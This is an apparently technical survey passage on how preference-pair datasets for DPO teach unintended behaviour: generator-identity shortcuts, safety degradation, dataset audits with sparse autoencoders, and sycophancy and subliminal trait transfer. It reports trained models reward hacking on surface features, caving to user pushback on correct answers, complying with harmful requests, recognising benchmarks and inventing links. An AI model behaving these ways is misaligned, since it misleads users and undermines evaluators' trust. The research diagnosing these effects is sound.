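Finally, a list of errors covers only what its author thought of. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out grammar and safety. A policy trained only on reversed facts about ice could still ramble, flatter the user or answer a different question. The proportions may also be wrong, because Rao and colleagues mixed their three types equally and Xu and colleagues picked from their five at random, but a policy's real mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Sorting a few hundred of the policy's own bad answers by type before making any edits would give a more realistic list and a better sense of how often to use each error.

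## What else differs between chosen and rejected responses

A dataset maker who changes "less dense" to "more dense" in the answer about ice knows nearly everything that differs between the two responses, but one who samples both responses freely knows only which models and prompts produced them. Suppose a large model writes "Ice is **less dense** than liquid water, because water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Would you like to know why?" and a small one writes "Ice floats because it is cold, and cold things rise." The bold type, percentage and closing question are typical of the large model, so they can predict the label, just as "Great question!" did in the first section.

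### How well one habit predicts the label

Curci and colleagues worked out how far a single habit gives the label away when one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen generator's responses that show some feature, such as bold type, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected generator. Now imagine someone who guesses the label from this feature alone. If only one response has bold type, the guesser picks that one as the chosen response. If both have it or neither does, the guesser tosses a coin. Because the two models write independently, the guesser is right with probability

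$$p_c(1-p_r)+\tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r+(1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big]=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_c-p_r)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and the bracket covers the coin tosses. If the rejected generator shows the feature more often, the guesser should bet against it, so the general formula is

$$\text{Acc}_f=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the large model uses bold type in 70% of its answers and the small one in 20%, only the chosen response has it in 56% of pairs. In another 38%, both responses or neither have it, and a random guess is right half the time, which adds 19 percentage points. Guessing by bold type is therefore right in 75% of pairs. A larger dataset doesn't reduce this figure, because the gap comes from the two models.

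The gap can also differ by subject. For example, a dataset might be half mathematics and half casual conversation. In mathematics, the large model writes numbered lists in 80% of its answers and the small one in 20%. In conversation, the rates are 10% and 70%. Both models average 45%, so a check on the whole dataset gives an accuracy of 50%, and lists look harmless. But the gap is +60 points in mathematics and −60 in conversation, and the accuracy within each subject is 80%. Because the policy's output depends on the prompt, it can learn to add lists in one subject and avoid them in the other.

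Two models can also be easy to tell apart without any striking difference between them, because small differences add up. For example, five unrelated features might each appear in 70% of the chosen generator's responses and 30% of the rejected generator's. Using one feature to pick the chosen response, with a coin toss for ties, gives an accuracy of 70%. Picking whichever response has more of the five, with the same rule for ties, gives 90%.

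With a pool of generators, the gap varies from pair to pair, and its average replaces $p_c-p_r$. If the model that uses bold type more often writes the chosen response in half of its pairings with the other model and the rejected response in the rest, the gaps of +50 and −50 points cancel. This only works if the roles vary within each subject. A pool also can't remove a tendency that good models share, so if better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

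### Fixed pairs against a judged pool

To see whether this affects training, Curci and colleagues took the OLMo 2 1B preference data, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts, had two models from one family write new responses, and labelled the larger model's response as better. They then trained six chat models with DPO on each version of the data. The table gives the change in their average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The last column averages the results for five pairs of generators from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, which they tried on four of the six chat models.

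| Policy | Score before training | Judged pool | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | Average of five fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 40.19 | +3.18 | +0.15 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.42 | +3.83 | +1.64 | +0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 35.98 | +2.64 | −1.02 | +0.15 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 44.48 | +1.14 | −2.99 | |
| Mistral 7B | 43.93 | +0.52 | −0.71 | +0.14 |
| Aya 23 8B | 37.50 | +1.77 | +0.76 | |

The judged data beat the Qwen3 pair for every policy, by 2.5 points on average. Half of that difference comes from IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as word limits, where the judged data added 8.8 points and the Qwen3 pair added nothing. For Mistral, two fixed pairs gained slightly more than the judged data. Gemma 2 27B over 9B gained 0.80 points, and OLMo 2 32B over 1B gained 0.53.

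Curci and colleagues also trained OLMo 2 1B, because the prompts might have suited it better than these six models. The judged data raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the five fixed pairs changed it by between −0.88 and +0.67 points.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the fixed pairs. They often worked best at the lowest learning rate in the original search, so an even lower one might have helped. Curci and colleagues later extended the search to lower rates, but the results for Qwen3 4B over 0.6B come from the original range.

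Length was the most obvious difference between the responses:

| Source of the pairs | Chosen response is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Judged pool | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 |

The chosen response is the longer one in more than four in five of the Qwen and Gemma pairs. Length doesn't reliably identify the chosen response in the OLMo 2 pairs, but policies trained on them were hardly any better than those trained on the Qwen and Gemma pairs.

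Curci and colleagues therefore recorded eleven formatting features of each answer to the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, including boxed answers, bold type, bullet points and the number of mathematical symbols. They then used a logistic regression to separate chosen from rejected responses by these features alone, without length or content. It scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for an OLMo 2 pair, and 100% of the time for another pair that they included to show how extreme the problem can become. Guessing would give 50%.

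Some of these features may reflect quality. For example, if a prompt asks for the final answer after a row of hash signs and only the larger model complies, the hash signs are evidence that it follows instructions better. Curci and colleagues argue that any marker the task requires would appear in both responses, but that is true only if the weaker model also complies.

After training on fixed pairs, the policy's implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more often than with judged data, though benchmark scores improved less. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which the policy earns a higher reward through features unrelated to quality. Alternatively, a 32B model's answer may be so much better than a 0.6B model's that any policy can rank them. The smaller benchmark gains favour reward hacking but don't prove it. A direct test would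 be to remove the spurious features and train again, but Curci and colleagues considered this impractical because the features vary by subject and no one can list them all.

Instead, they increased the number of generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding benchmark, drew each pair from two different tiers, and labelled the response from the higher tier as better. Compared with the average fixed pair, the gain rose from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B, from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 0.15 to 0.54 for Qwen1.5 4B. For Mistral, it fell from 0.14 to 0.06. All four gains remained well below those from the judged data.

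Most of the improvement was again on IFEval, where those first three policies gained 6 to 9 points. Because IFEval helped to determine the tiers, the new data may simply contain clearer differences in following instructions. The mixture is also only a partial fix by design. It makes pairs harder to label from a few of the models' habits, but top-tier models always write chosen responses and bottom-tier models always write rejected ones, so anyone who could recognise all nine models could still label every pair.

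### Why fixed pairs worked elsewhere

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who chose responses from Qwen 2.5 3B over those from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and found that the resulting pairs worked as well as Tülu 3's judged data. Pairs from the same two models also raised OLMo 2 7B's score on eleven benchmarks from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's own judged data. Several differences in setup could help explain the discrepancy.

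One difference between the studies is the policy they trained. Geng and colleagues used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, whereas Curci and colleagues mostly used smaller or older models already released for chat. A finished chat model may have less to gain. But this can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 2 1B was not a finished chat model, and it improved when trained on judged data but not when trained on fixed pairs.

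The training schedules differed too. Geng and colleagues tried datasets of 100,000 to 265,000 pairs in batches of 32, and usually did slightly better with part of the data than with all of it. For their best setup, they ran five random seeds and kept the best, as Tülu 3's developers had done. Curci and colleagues always trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. If a policy learns the useful difference first and the generators' habits later, a fixed schedule could stop training at the wrong point.

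Length may also have had opposite effects in the two studies. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. They suspect that the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it hit the token limit. A few such responses can raise an average a lot, so the typical chosen response may still have been longer than the typical rejected one. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, so such responses could not have raised the average length of their rejected responses.

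Finally, the benchmarks differed. About a third of Geng and colleagues' 6.2-point gain for the Tülu model came from AlpacaEval 2, a judged benchmark on which the model's score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Curci and colleagues used no test of this kind. However, the Tülu model also gained 7 to 11 points on IFEval and the two mathematics benchmarks, and Curci and colleagues used counterparts of all three. An experiment would have to vary these differences one at a time to show which matter.

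*Olmo 3* reports using fixed pairs successfully, but with precautions. The developers tuned the dataset size because more pairs did not always give a better policy. For the Instruct models, they added judged pairs and limited the difference in length between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens in chat and multi-turn data. They set no such limit for reasoning tasks, where longer answers helped.

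They also found that a judge and a large pool are not enough. When they switched to a newer judge and newer generators, the resulting policy got worse, probably because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs contained little contrast. To fix this, they included responses from weaker models in every set and always rejected the worst response. This restores the contrast, but presumably most rejected responses then come from weak models, so a generator's identity predicts the label better than before.

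### When stronger models made policies less safe

The evidence on how many models to use is different for safety training. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned six pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then trained each with DPO on responses to the same 10,000 safety-related prompts, varying only the source of the responses. Each trained model then answered 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The attack success rate is the share of answers rated 5, so lower is better.

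| Chosen over rejected | Average attack success rate | Range over six policies |
|---|---|---|
| Response people preferred in the original dataset, over the policy's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's response, over the policy's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's response, over the policy's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best over worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 4–41% |
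| Best over worst from eleven models, including GPT-4o | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best over worst of the policy's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |

In the rows marked "best over worst", a reward model chose the responses. Pairs written entirely by the policy gave the lowest rate for all six models. Pairing the policy's responses with GPT-4o's gave a rate almost four times as high. The pattern was the same with prompts from a second safety dataset.

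On five general benchmarks, by contrast, the choice of data changed a policy's average score by no more than two points. All five test knowledge and common sense, which 10,000 preference pairs may not affect much, so similar scores don't show that the data were equally good for everything except safety.

The advantage of self-written pairs also depends on how attack success is measured. Wang and colleagues report a second, keyword-based success rate, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack. By that measure, the eleven-model pool did better than self-written pairs for five policies and equally well for the sixth. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since a policy can refuse in other words, but policies trained on the pool may have learned the standard phrases better.

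When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses almost perfectly. With self-written pairs, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected responses overlapped. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to imitate surface features of GPT-4o's text and did not learn when to refuse.

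However, making chosen and rejected responses harder to tell apart did not always help. Across all the datasets, policies were safest when the classifier had moderate success at separating them. If the classifier fails completely, the chosen and rejected responses may not differ in safety, or the labels may contradict one another.

Wang and colleagues then tried to find which features were responsible, using the pairs that rank a preferred response from the original dataset above the policy's own. The attack success rate was 51% before any change, 49% after they matched average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt. With 100 test requests, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so no change clearly helped or hurt.

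Training on a real difference between two generators can also make a model worse. In safety tests by Geng and colleagues, training the Tülu model to prefer Qwen 2.5 3B's responses over the 1.5B model's lowered its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, from 90.1% to 74.7%. Tülu 3's judged data lowered it to 79.1%. They suggest that the policy learned from the contrast between the two generators, because the 3B model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B one. That doesn't explain why preferring Llama 3B's responses over Llama 1B's also lowered resistance, to 82.0%, since the larger Llama resists jailbreaks better than the smaller one.

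### Few models or many

Curci and colleagues recommend more generators and Wang and colleagues recommend only one, but the conflict is mostly in the wording. Both found that using two models with fixed roles worked badly. Curci and colleagues call this arrangement a single pair, while Wang and colleagues count it as multi-model data.

In the safety results, attacks succeed more often the better a generator's identity predicts the label. When GPT-4o always writes the chosen response and the policy always writes the rejected one, identity predicts the label perfectly, and attacks succeed about 54% of the time. When a reward model ranks responses from a pool of models, identity partly predicts the label, because some models win more often than others, and attacks succeed 22% to 28% of the time. When the policy writes both responses, identity can't predict the label, and attacks succeed 14% of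 the time.

The two studies' results on general benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. Both studies used TruthfulQA and the ARC science questions, where Curci and colleagues' judged data beat the Qwen3 pair by an average of only 0.3 and 1.5 points. The large difference was on IFEval, which Wang and colleagues did not use.

Self-written pairs might also be safer because they are on-policy or because of how they were labelled. Taking both responses from a single model other than the policy would separate the effect of on-policy data from that of removing differences between generators, but neither study did this. A reward model labelled the self-written pairs, whereas the pairs with fixed roles were labelled by the source of each response. The fairest comparison is between self-written pairs and the pools, because a reward model labelled both. Self-written pairs have an advantage of 8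 to 14 points over the pools, compared with 40 points over the pairs with GPT-4o. These results are consistent with harm coming from predictable generator identity, but they don't isolate it as the cause.

### Controls and their gaps

**Matching length** is the easiest control, but it leaves every other difference in style in place. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, examined human preferences between model-written descriptions of emotions in videos. A simple classifier identified from the text which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time. Predicting people's preferences from only the descriptions' lengths and the models' names scored 65.8 on a measure similar to accuracy, against 66.8 for a trained 7B judge that was given the video and its audio. Among pairs of similar length, the scores were 64.4 and 65.3, so matching length hardly weakened the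 shortcut.

A cap on the length difference, such as Olmo 3's 100 tokens, controls even less. If every chosen response is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one, all the pairs pass the cap and length still predicts every label.

**Using the same generator for both responses** removes differences between models, but the labeling method can introduce new ones. Suppose a model uses bold type in 40% of its answers, and a judge prefers the bold answer 70% of the time when only one has it. Exactly one answer has bold type in 48% of pairs, so bold type predicts the label with an accuracy of $0.48\times0.7+0.52\times0.5$, or about 60%. If the label comes from two different prompts instead, differences in their wording show up in the responses. *G-Zero* (2026) takes this approach, drawing both responses from one model under closely matched contexts and training the model to do without a hint. It also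 drops pairs with a very large gap between the responses.

**Assigning generators at random** means drawing two models from a pool for each prompt and having a judge choose the better response. This removes the fixed roles, but better models still win more often. In the emotion data, the models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of models. If model A beats model B in 800 of 1,000 pairs, the dataset maker could keep all 200 of B's wins and a random 200 of A's. Knowing which model wrote a response then doesn't help predict its label, but the dataset loses 60% of the pairs and whatever the policy could have learned from A being better overall. The balance also has to hold within each subject, for the same reason as with the numbered lists.

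Labels by construction are harder to balance, because swapping the roles of a large and a small model would make the labels wrong. One way around this is to have each model write under both a careful and a careless prompt. Half the pairs would put A's careful answer over B's careless one, and the other half would put B's careful answer over A's careless one. Write $p_{A+}$ and $p_{A-}$ for how often A shows a feature under the careful and careless prompts, and likewise for B. The average gap is

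$$\tfrac12\big[(p_{A+}-p_{B-})+(p_{B+}-p_{A-})\big]=\tfrac12\big[(p_{A+}-p_{A-})+(p_{B+}-p_{B-})\big]$$

On the right, each model is compared only with itself, so a trait that A shows under both prompts cancels out. The chosen and rejected responses still differ in anything the careful prompt encourages in both models, such as longer answers.

**Balancing style** targets specific features directly. The dataset maker can select pairs so that bold type is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, have one model rewrite both responses in the same style, or add neutral pairs that label a difference in style as a tie. Selecting pairs works only for features that somebody thought to list, and rewriting can change the content. Balancing can also remove real differences in quality. Yang and colleagues warn that this may have happened when they trained a reward model to ignore length and the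 generators' win rates, after which what remained predicted human preferences little better than chance. Even when style is balanced, the pairs may still contain differences too faint to see in any one response, such as the tendency to agree with users that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces to ordinary-looking pairs.

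## Finding out what the pairs will teach

A dataset maker can balance bold type between the chosen and rejected responses only after noticing that it predicts the label. The label records which response won, but not why. Reading the pairs helps when the difference is visible, and language models can now do much of that reading. But a policy can also learn something that no single pair shows, which is much harder to find.

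### Turning labels back into principles

Constitutional AI starts with written principles and produces labels. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, go the other way. They start with labelled pairs and look for a short list of principles, called a constitution, that lets a language model reproduce the labels:

$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\,p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{with } |c|\le n$$

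Here $p_o$ stands for the original labels, $p_M(c)$ for the labels that model $M$ gives when it follows constitution $c$, and $n$ for the largest number of principles allowed. The search has five steps:

1. A language model looks at one labelled pair at a time and proposes principles that would explain the label, such as choosing the more polite response.
2. An embedding model sorts the proposals into clusters of similar principles.
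3. The method keeps one random principle from each cluster.
4. A language model applies each principle to the pairs and votes for one response or declares the principle irrelevant.
5. The method drops principles that rarely apply or that don't help to reproduce the labels, and keeps the best $n$ of the rest.

Findeis and colleagues first tried this on sets of 30 pairs that followed three known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. The constitutions often came close to the real rules. For a harder test, they took human-labelled pairs from AlpacaEval and reversed every label, so that a model judging by its default preferences would usually be wrong. GPT-4o wrote a constitution from 65 of these pairs and then labelled 65 new ones. It agreed with 66% of the reversed labels, compared with 27% without a constitution. With 324 pairs for each step, the figures were 61% and 34%.

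GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing with the same constitutions, so the result depends on both the principles and the model that applies them. A constitution that reproduces 61% of the labels also leaves a lot unexplained. Findeis and colleagues describe it as a lossy summary and say that others might fit equally well. For example, "prefer the answer that explains the cause" and "prefer the answer that gives a number" would both pick the right answer about ice.

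The method also begins with explanations of individual pairs, so it is unlikely to produce a principle about a difference that the language model can't detect in any single pair.

### Finding features that predict the label

A sparse autoencoder can find differences without anyone proposing them first. It works like the autoencoder in LENS, except that it can use only a few of the numbers between its encoder and decoder for each input. Because it has to rebuild the input from so few numbers, each number, called a feature, tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as the use of emoji.

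Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, apply this to pairs. They compute an embedding of each response and subtract one from the other. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild the difference $e_\Delta$:

$$z=\text{top}\big(We_\Delta+b\big),\qquad \hat e_\Delta=Vz+c$$

$W$, $V$, $b$ and $c$ are learned numbers. The function "top" keeps the strongest features and sets the others to zero. Movva and colleagues use 32 features, and about four of them are active in a typical pair.

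GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the two responses differ. To check the description, the researchers have a smaller model use it to annotate 300 other pairs, and they keep the feature only if these annotations match the feature's values well enough. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

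Across seven datasets, the features predicted labels with an average score of 0.672, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A reward model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.766, so a handful of features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing. In one dataset that includes labellers' own explanations, 60% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

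Much of the method's value for generated data comes before labelling, because the features show how the responses differ and therefore which preferences the dataset can teach. In PRISM, whose responses come from 21 models, the responses to a prompt differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment gave labellers the same instructions as PRISM, but a single model wrote four responses at once, with instructions to express diverse values. Those responses differ in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. A dataset maker can run this check on a small batch and change the generation method before paying for labels.

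With labels, the regression shows what wins:

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
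| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The refusals on LMArena, a site where users vote between two chatbots, were often correct responses to harmful requests. When Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. The original labels on those pairs were evidently responsible for the low accuracy.

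In these pairs, the labellers seem to have disliked sustainability as a topic because it had little to do with the prompts. Political opposition is a less likely explanation, since most of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic in answers where it is relevant.

Movva and colleagues found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including a dislike of refusals, which the older method missed. But they left out mathematics, coding and other questions with a correct answer, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. For example, "ice is less dense than water" and "ice is more dense than water" have very similar embeddings. On pairs like these, their method might miss a preference for correct answers and report one for bold type instead.

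### An audit of Olmo 3's preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went beyond predicting labels to predicting what a policy learns from Dolci, the data behind Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's demonstrations and trained a sparse autoencoder on that model's internal activations. The autoencoder's features therefore reflect distinctions that the policy itself makes. One behaviour often splits into many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to occur together.

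They then looked for parts of the dataset where the labels favour a group of features unusually strongly. For a set of pairs $B$ and a feature group $R$, the measure is

$$\Delta_{B,R}=\text{mean of }u_R\text{ in }B\;-\;\text{mean of }u_R\text{ in all other pairs}$$

where $u_R$ is how much more often the features in $R$ appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. Subtracting the rest of the dataset removes differences that hold everywhere, such as longer chosen responses activating more features of every kind. The sets of pairs can be based on what the responses discuss or on what the prompts ask.

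To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2=0.9$) for sets based on responses, and 58% for sets based on prompts. Many of the prompt-based sets make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have little visible effect.

These are good predictions, but the test used prompts from Dolci and measured the same kind of features that produced the predictions. It is weaker evidence about behaviour in situations that the dataset doesn't contain.

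The audit found pairs that reward complying with unsafe requests. As it predicted, DPO made the policy comply with more harmful requests on standard safety tests, and the same happened with three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, so the policies became more willing to answer in general. The sets based on prompts turned up four rarer problems:

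- agreeing too readily with users' speculative ideas about physics
- writing fan fiction on taboo subjects
- recognising which benchmark a test question comes from
- adding links for sensitive topics, almost all of them invented

### Four ways to stop a policy learning something

Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward behind the labels as a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as accuracy, politeness and bold type. If $c_i(x,y)$ measures how strongly response $y$ to prompt $x$ expresses concept $i$, the best policy $\pi^*$ is related to the starting policy $\pi_0$ by

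$$\log\pi^*(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\frac1\beta\sum_i\log c_i(x,y)+K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ depends only on the prompt. To stop the policy learning an unwanted concept, developers need to remove that concept's term or account for it in some other way. Bhalla and colleagues compared four interventions.

| Intervention | What changes during training |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developers remove the pairs or tokens that express the concept |
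| Inoculation prompting | The prompt asks for the concept, and developers drop this request after training |
| Activation steering | Developers push the policy's internal activations towards the concept |
| Reward shaping | Developers subtract the concept's score $s$ from the reward, giving $r'=r-\lambda s$ |

In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the trait that the policy shouldn't pick up, for example "use plenty of bold type". The bold type in the chosen response is then predictable from the prompt, so training is less likely to make the policy use more of it when nobody asks for it.

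The researchers first planted traits such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a tendency to mention goblins in 5% of the training data. All four interventions could suppress these traits, though removing single tokens worked less well for diffuse ones such as cheerfulness.

Results on the real problems were more mixed. Reward shaping and token filtering worked best against excess formatting, usually with little loss on general benchmarks. For safety, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safety. Activation steering worked poorly when applied to the chosen responses, apparently because training bypassed it, but worked better when applied to the rejected ones.

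The formula's sum assumes that the concepts are independent, but often they aren't. Interventions against bold type also reduced tables, emoji and horizontal lines, because many of the detectors responded to elaborate formatting in general. The sparse autoencoder's features were more selective but reduced formatting less overall.

The four rarer problems were even harder to fix. The best intervention reduced each on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. Agreeing too readily about physics combines a subject, a tone and a judgment about the user's claim, and the policy needs to keep parts of all three. Removing the offending preference pairs wasn't enough to fix the fan fiction problem. The demonstrations from earlier training contained a much larger set of similar stories, so other pairs that encourage fan fiction in general may have strengthened the unwanted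 kind too.

Bhalla and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in general, meaning excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, but found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics set. On their tests, the Llama model was already quite sycophantic before DPO and changed only slightly after it. These results might suggest that Olmo 3's preference data has little to do with the problem.

### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

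In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with a narrower test and Olmo 3's own 7B model. They asked 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of eleven ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model admit its mistake. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

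Olmo-3-7B gave in 12% of the time before DPO, 32% after it, and 33% after reinforcement learning. Half of the DPO data consists of fixed pairs, in which the response from Qwen3 32B is always preferred to the one from Qwen3 0.6B. Most of the rest consists of judged pairs. Training on the judged pairs alone gave a rate of 21%. Training on the fixed pairs alone gave 38% in the full results, although the figure in the main text is 35%.

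The rise depends on how the user objects. DPO made the model much more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user objected vaguely. In a further test, where the user named a particular wrong answer, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% afterwards, so the rate had little room to rise.

The fixed pairs suggest where the habit comes from. On the same test, Qwen3 32B gives in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. Because training on fixed pairs recovers the log-ratio of the two generators' probabilities for a text, Blank and colleagues tried the log-ratio of the generators' sycophancy rates as a predictor:

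$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates for the chosen and the rejected generator. They used nine generators from three families to build 15 new sets of pairs, always with two models from the same family, and trained Olmo's 7B model on each. The log-ratio predicted the trained policy's sycophancy with an $R^2$ of 0.76. The table shows some of the results, with all rates in percent.

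| Chosen over rejected | Chosen generator's rate | Rejected generator's rate | Log-ratio | Policy's rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3 | 6.7 | −0.2 | 24.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4 | 27.1 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1 | 46.4 | −0.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
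| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6 | 13.6 | −3.1 | 0.6 |

The last row uses the same prompts and responses as the first, with the labels reversed. The policy ended at 0.6% instead of 38%, well below its starting rate of 12%, so the direction of the contrast must be what matters.

The ratio predicts large effects much better than small ones. The OLMo 2 rows match its prediction, because the smaller model gives in more often and choosing its responses made the policy more sycophantic. The Qwen3 14B and 4B rows don't, because the 14B model gives in slightly less often, yet choosing its responses doubled the policy's rate. Something else that comes with a larger model probably contributes. Much of the fit also depends on Qwen3 0.6B, which almost never gives in. Without the sets that include it, the published rates give an $R^2$ of only about 0.2.

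The finding also holds for another policy. Tülu 3's official DPO data, whose pairs were all judged, lowered the sycophancy of its 8B model from 11% to 7%. With the same prompts but fixed pairs of responses from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised Olmo's rate to only 21%. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses, including KTO, raised it at least as much as DPO did. So the policy seems to learn mostly from the difference between the generators. Geng and colleagues found the same for differences in quality.

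### Looking for the pairs responsible

Blank and colleagues then searched Olmo 3's data for the cause. Only 4% of the pairs contain a conversation of more than one turn, which the tested behaviour requires. They found 11 of these in which the user corrected a fact, and none had labels that rewarded giving in. The user was usually asking for an update that the model had missed, and both responses made it.

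The pairs might still have taught a general habit of agreement, so a judge model scored every response for how far it endorsed the user's view. About 6% of chosen responses and 6% of rejected ones expressed agreement. When only one response in a pair endorsed a belief, it was the chosen one 87.3% of the time if the belief was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false. Anyone reading these pairs would expect them to make a policy less sycophantic.

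Filtering the training pairs also failed. The researchers compared the policy's activations before and after DPO to find the direction in which they had shifted when the policy gave in. They ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's two responses matched that direction. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs had little effect, although in earlier work on a different behaviour, removing the top 30,000 had eliminated 63% of the problem.

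Random samples of the fixed pairs show why. The policy's sycophancy rate was 14% after training on 10,000 of them, 27% after 50,000 and 31% after 75,000. Someone could therefore delete over 70% of the full dataset at random and keep nearly all of the sycophancy, because it doesn't come from a particular set of pairs that could be removed.

This evidence comes only from policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters and a test of one kind of sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. Bhalla and colleagues measured a different kind and trained a different model, so both sets of results can be right.

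### How faint signals add up

The sycophancy result resembles an effect called subliminal learning. In the best-known experiment, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model on the numbers, and it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. In the original experiments, reported on Anthropic's alignment blog in 2025, the effect was unreliable when the two models came from different base models, which suggested that the lists contained patterns specific to one model.

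Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a more general explanation. A developer can describe a behaviour with a system prompt $s$, an instruction placed before the conversation, such as "You really love owls." Their hypothesis is that the log probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is roughly a product of two lists of numbers:

$$\log P(y\mid x,s)\approx\phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

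One list, $\phi(s)$, depends only on the system prompt, and the other, $\psi(x,y)$, only on the prompt and response. About 10,000 numbers in each list are enough for a good approximation. This property is called log-linearity.

It turns behaviours into directions. With $\varnothing$ for an empty system prompt, the direction of owl-loving is $v=\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$. Any response has some small component along $v$, including a list of numbers, because the instruction to love owls makes it slightly more or less probable. For a preference pair, what counts is the difference between the two responses:

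$$w=v\cdot\big[\psi(x,y_c)-\psi(x,y_r)\big]$$

The value of $w$ is positive if the system prompt would make the model favour the chosen response more than it already does. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, assume that fine-tuning hardly changes $\psi$ and mostly moves the model's default position $\phi(\varnothing)$, in a direction set by the sum over all the training examples. Under this assumption, if that sum has a large component along $v$, the trained model behaves as if someone had given it the system prompt.

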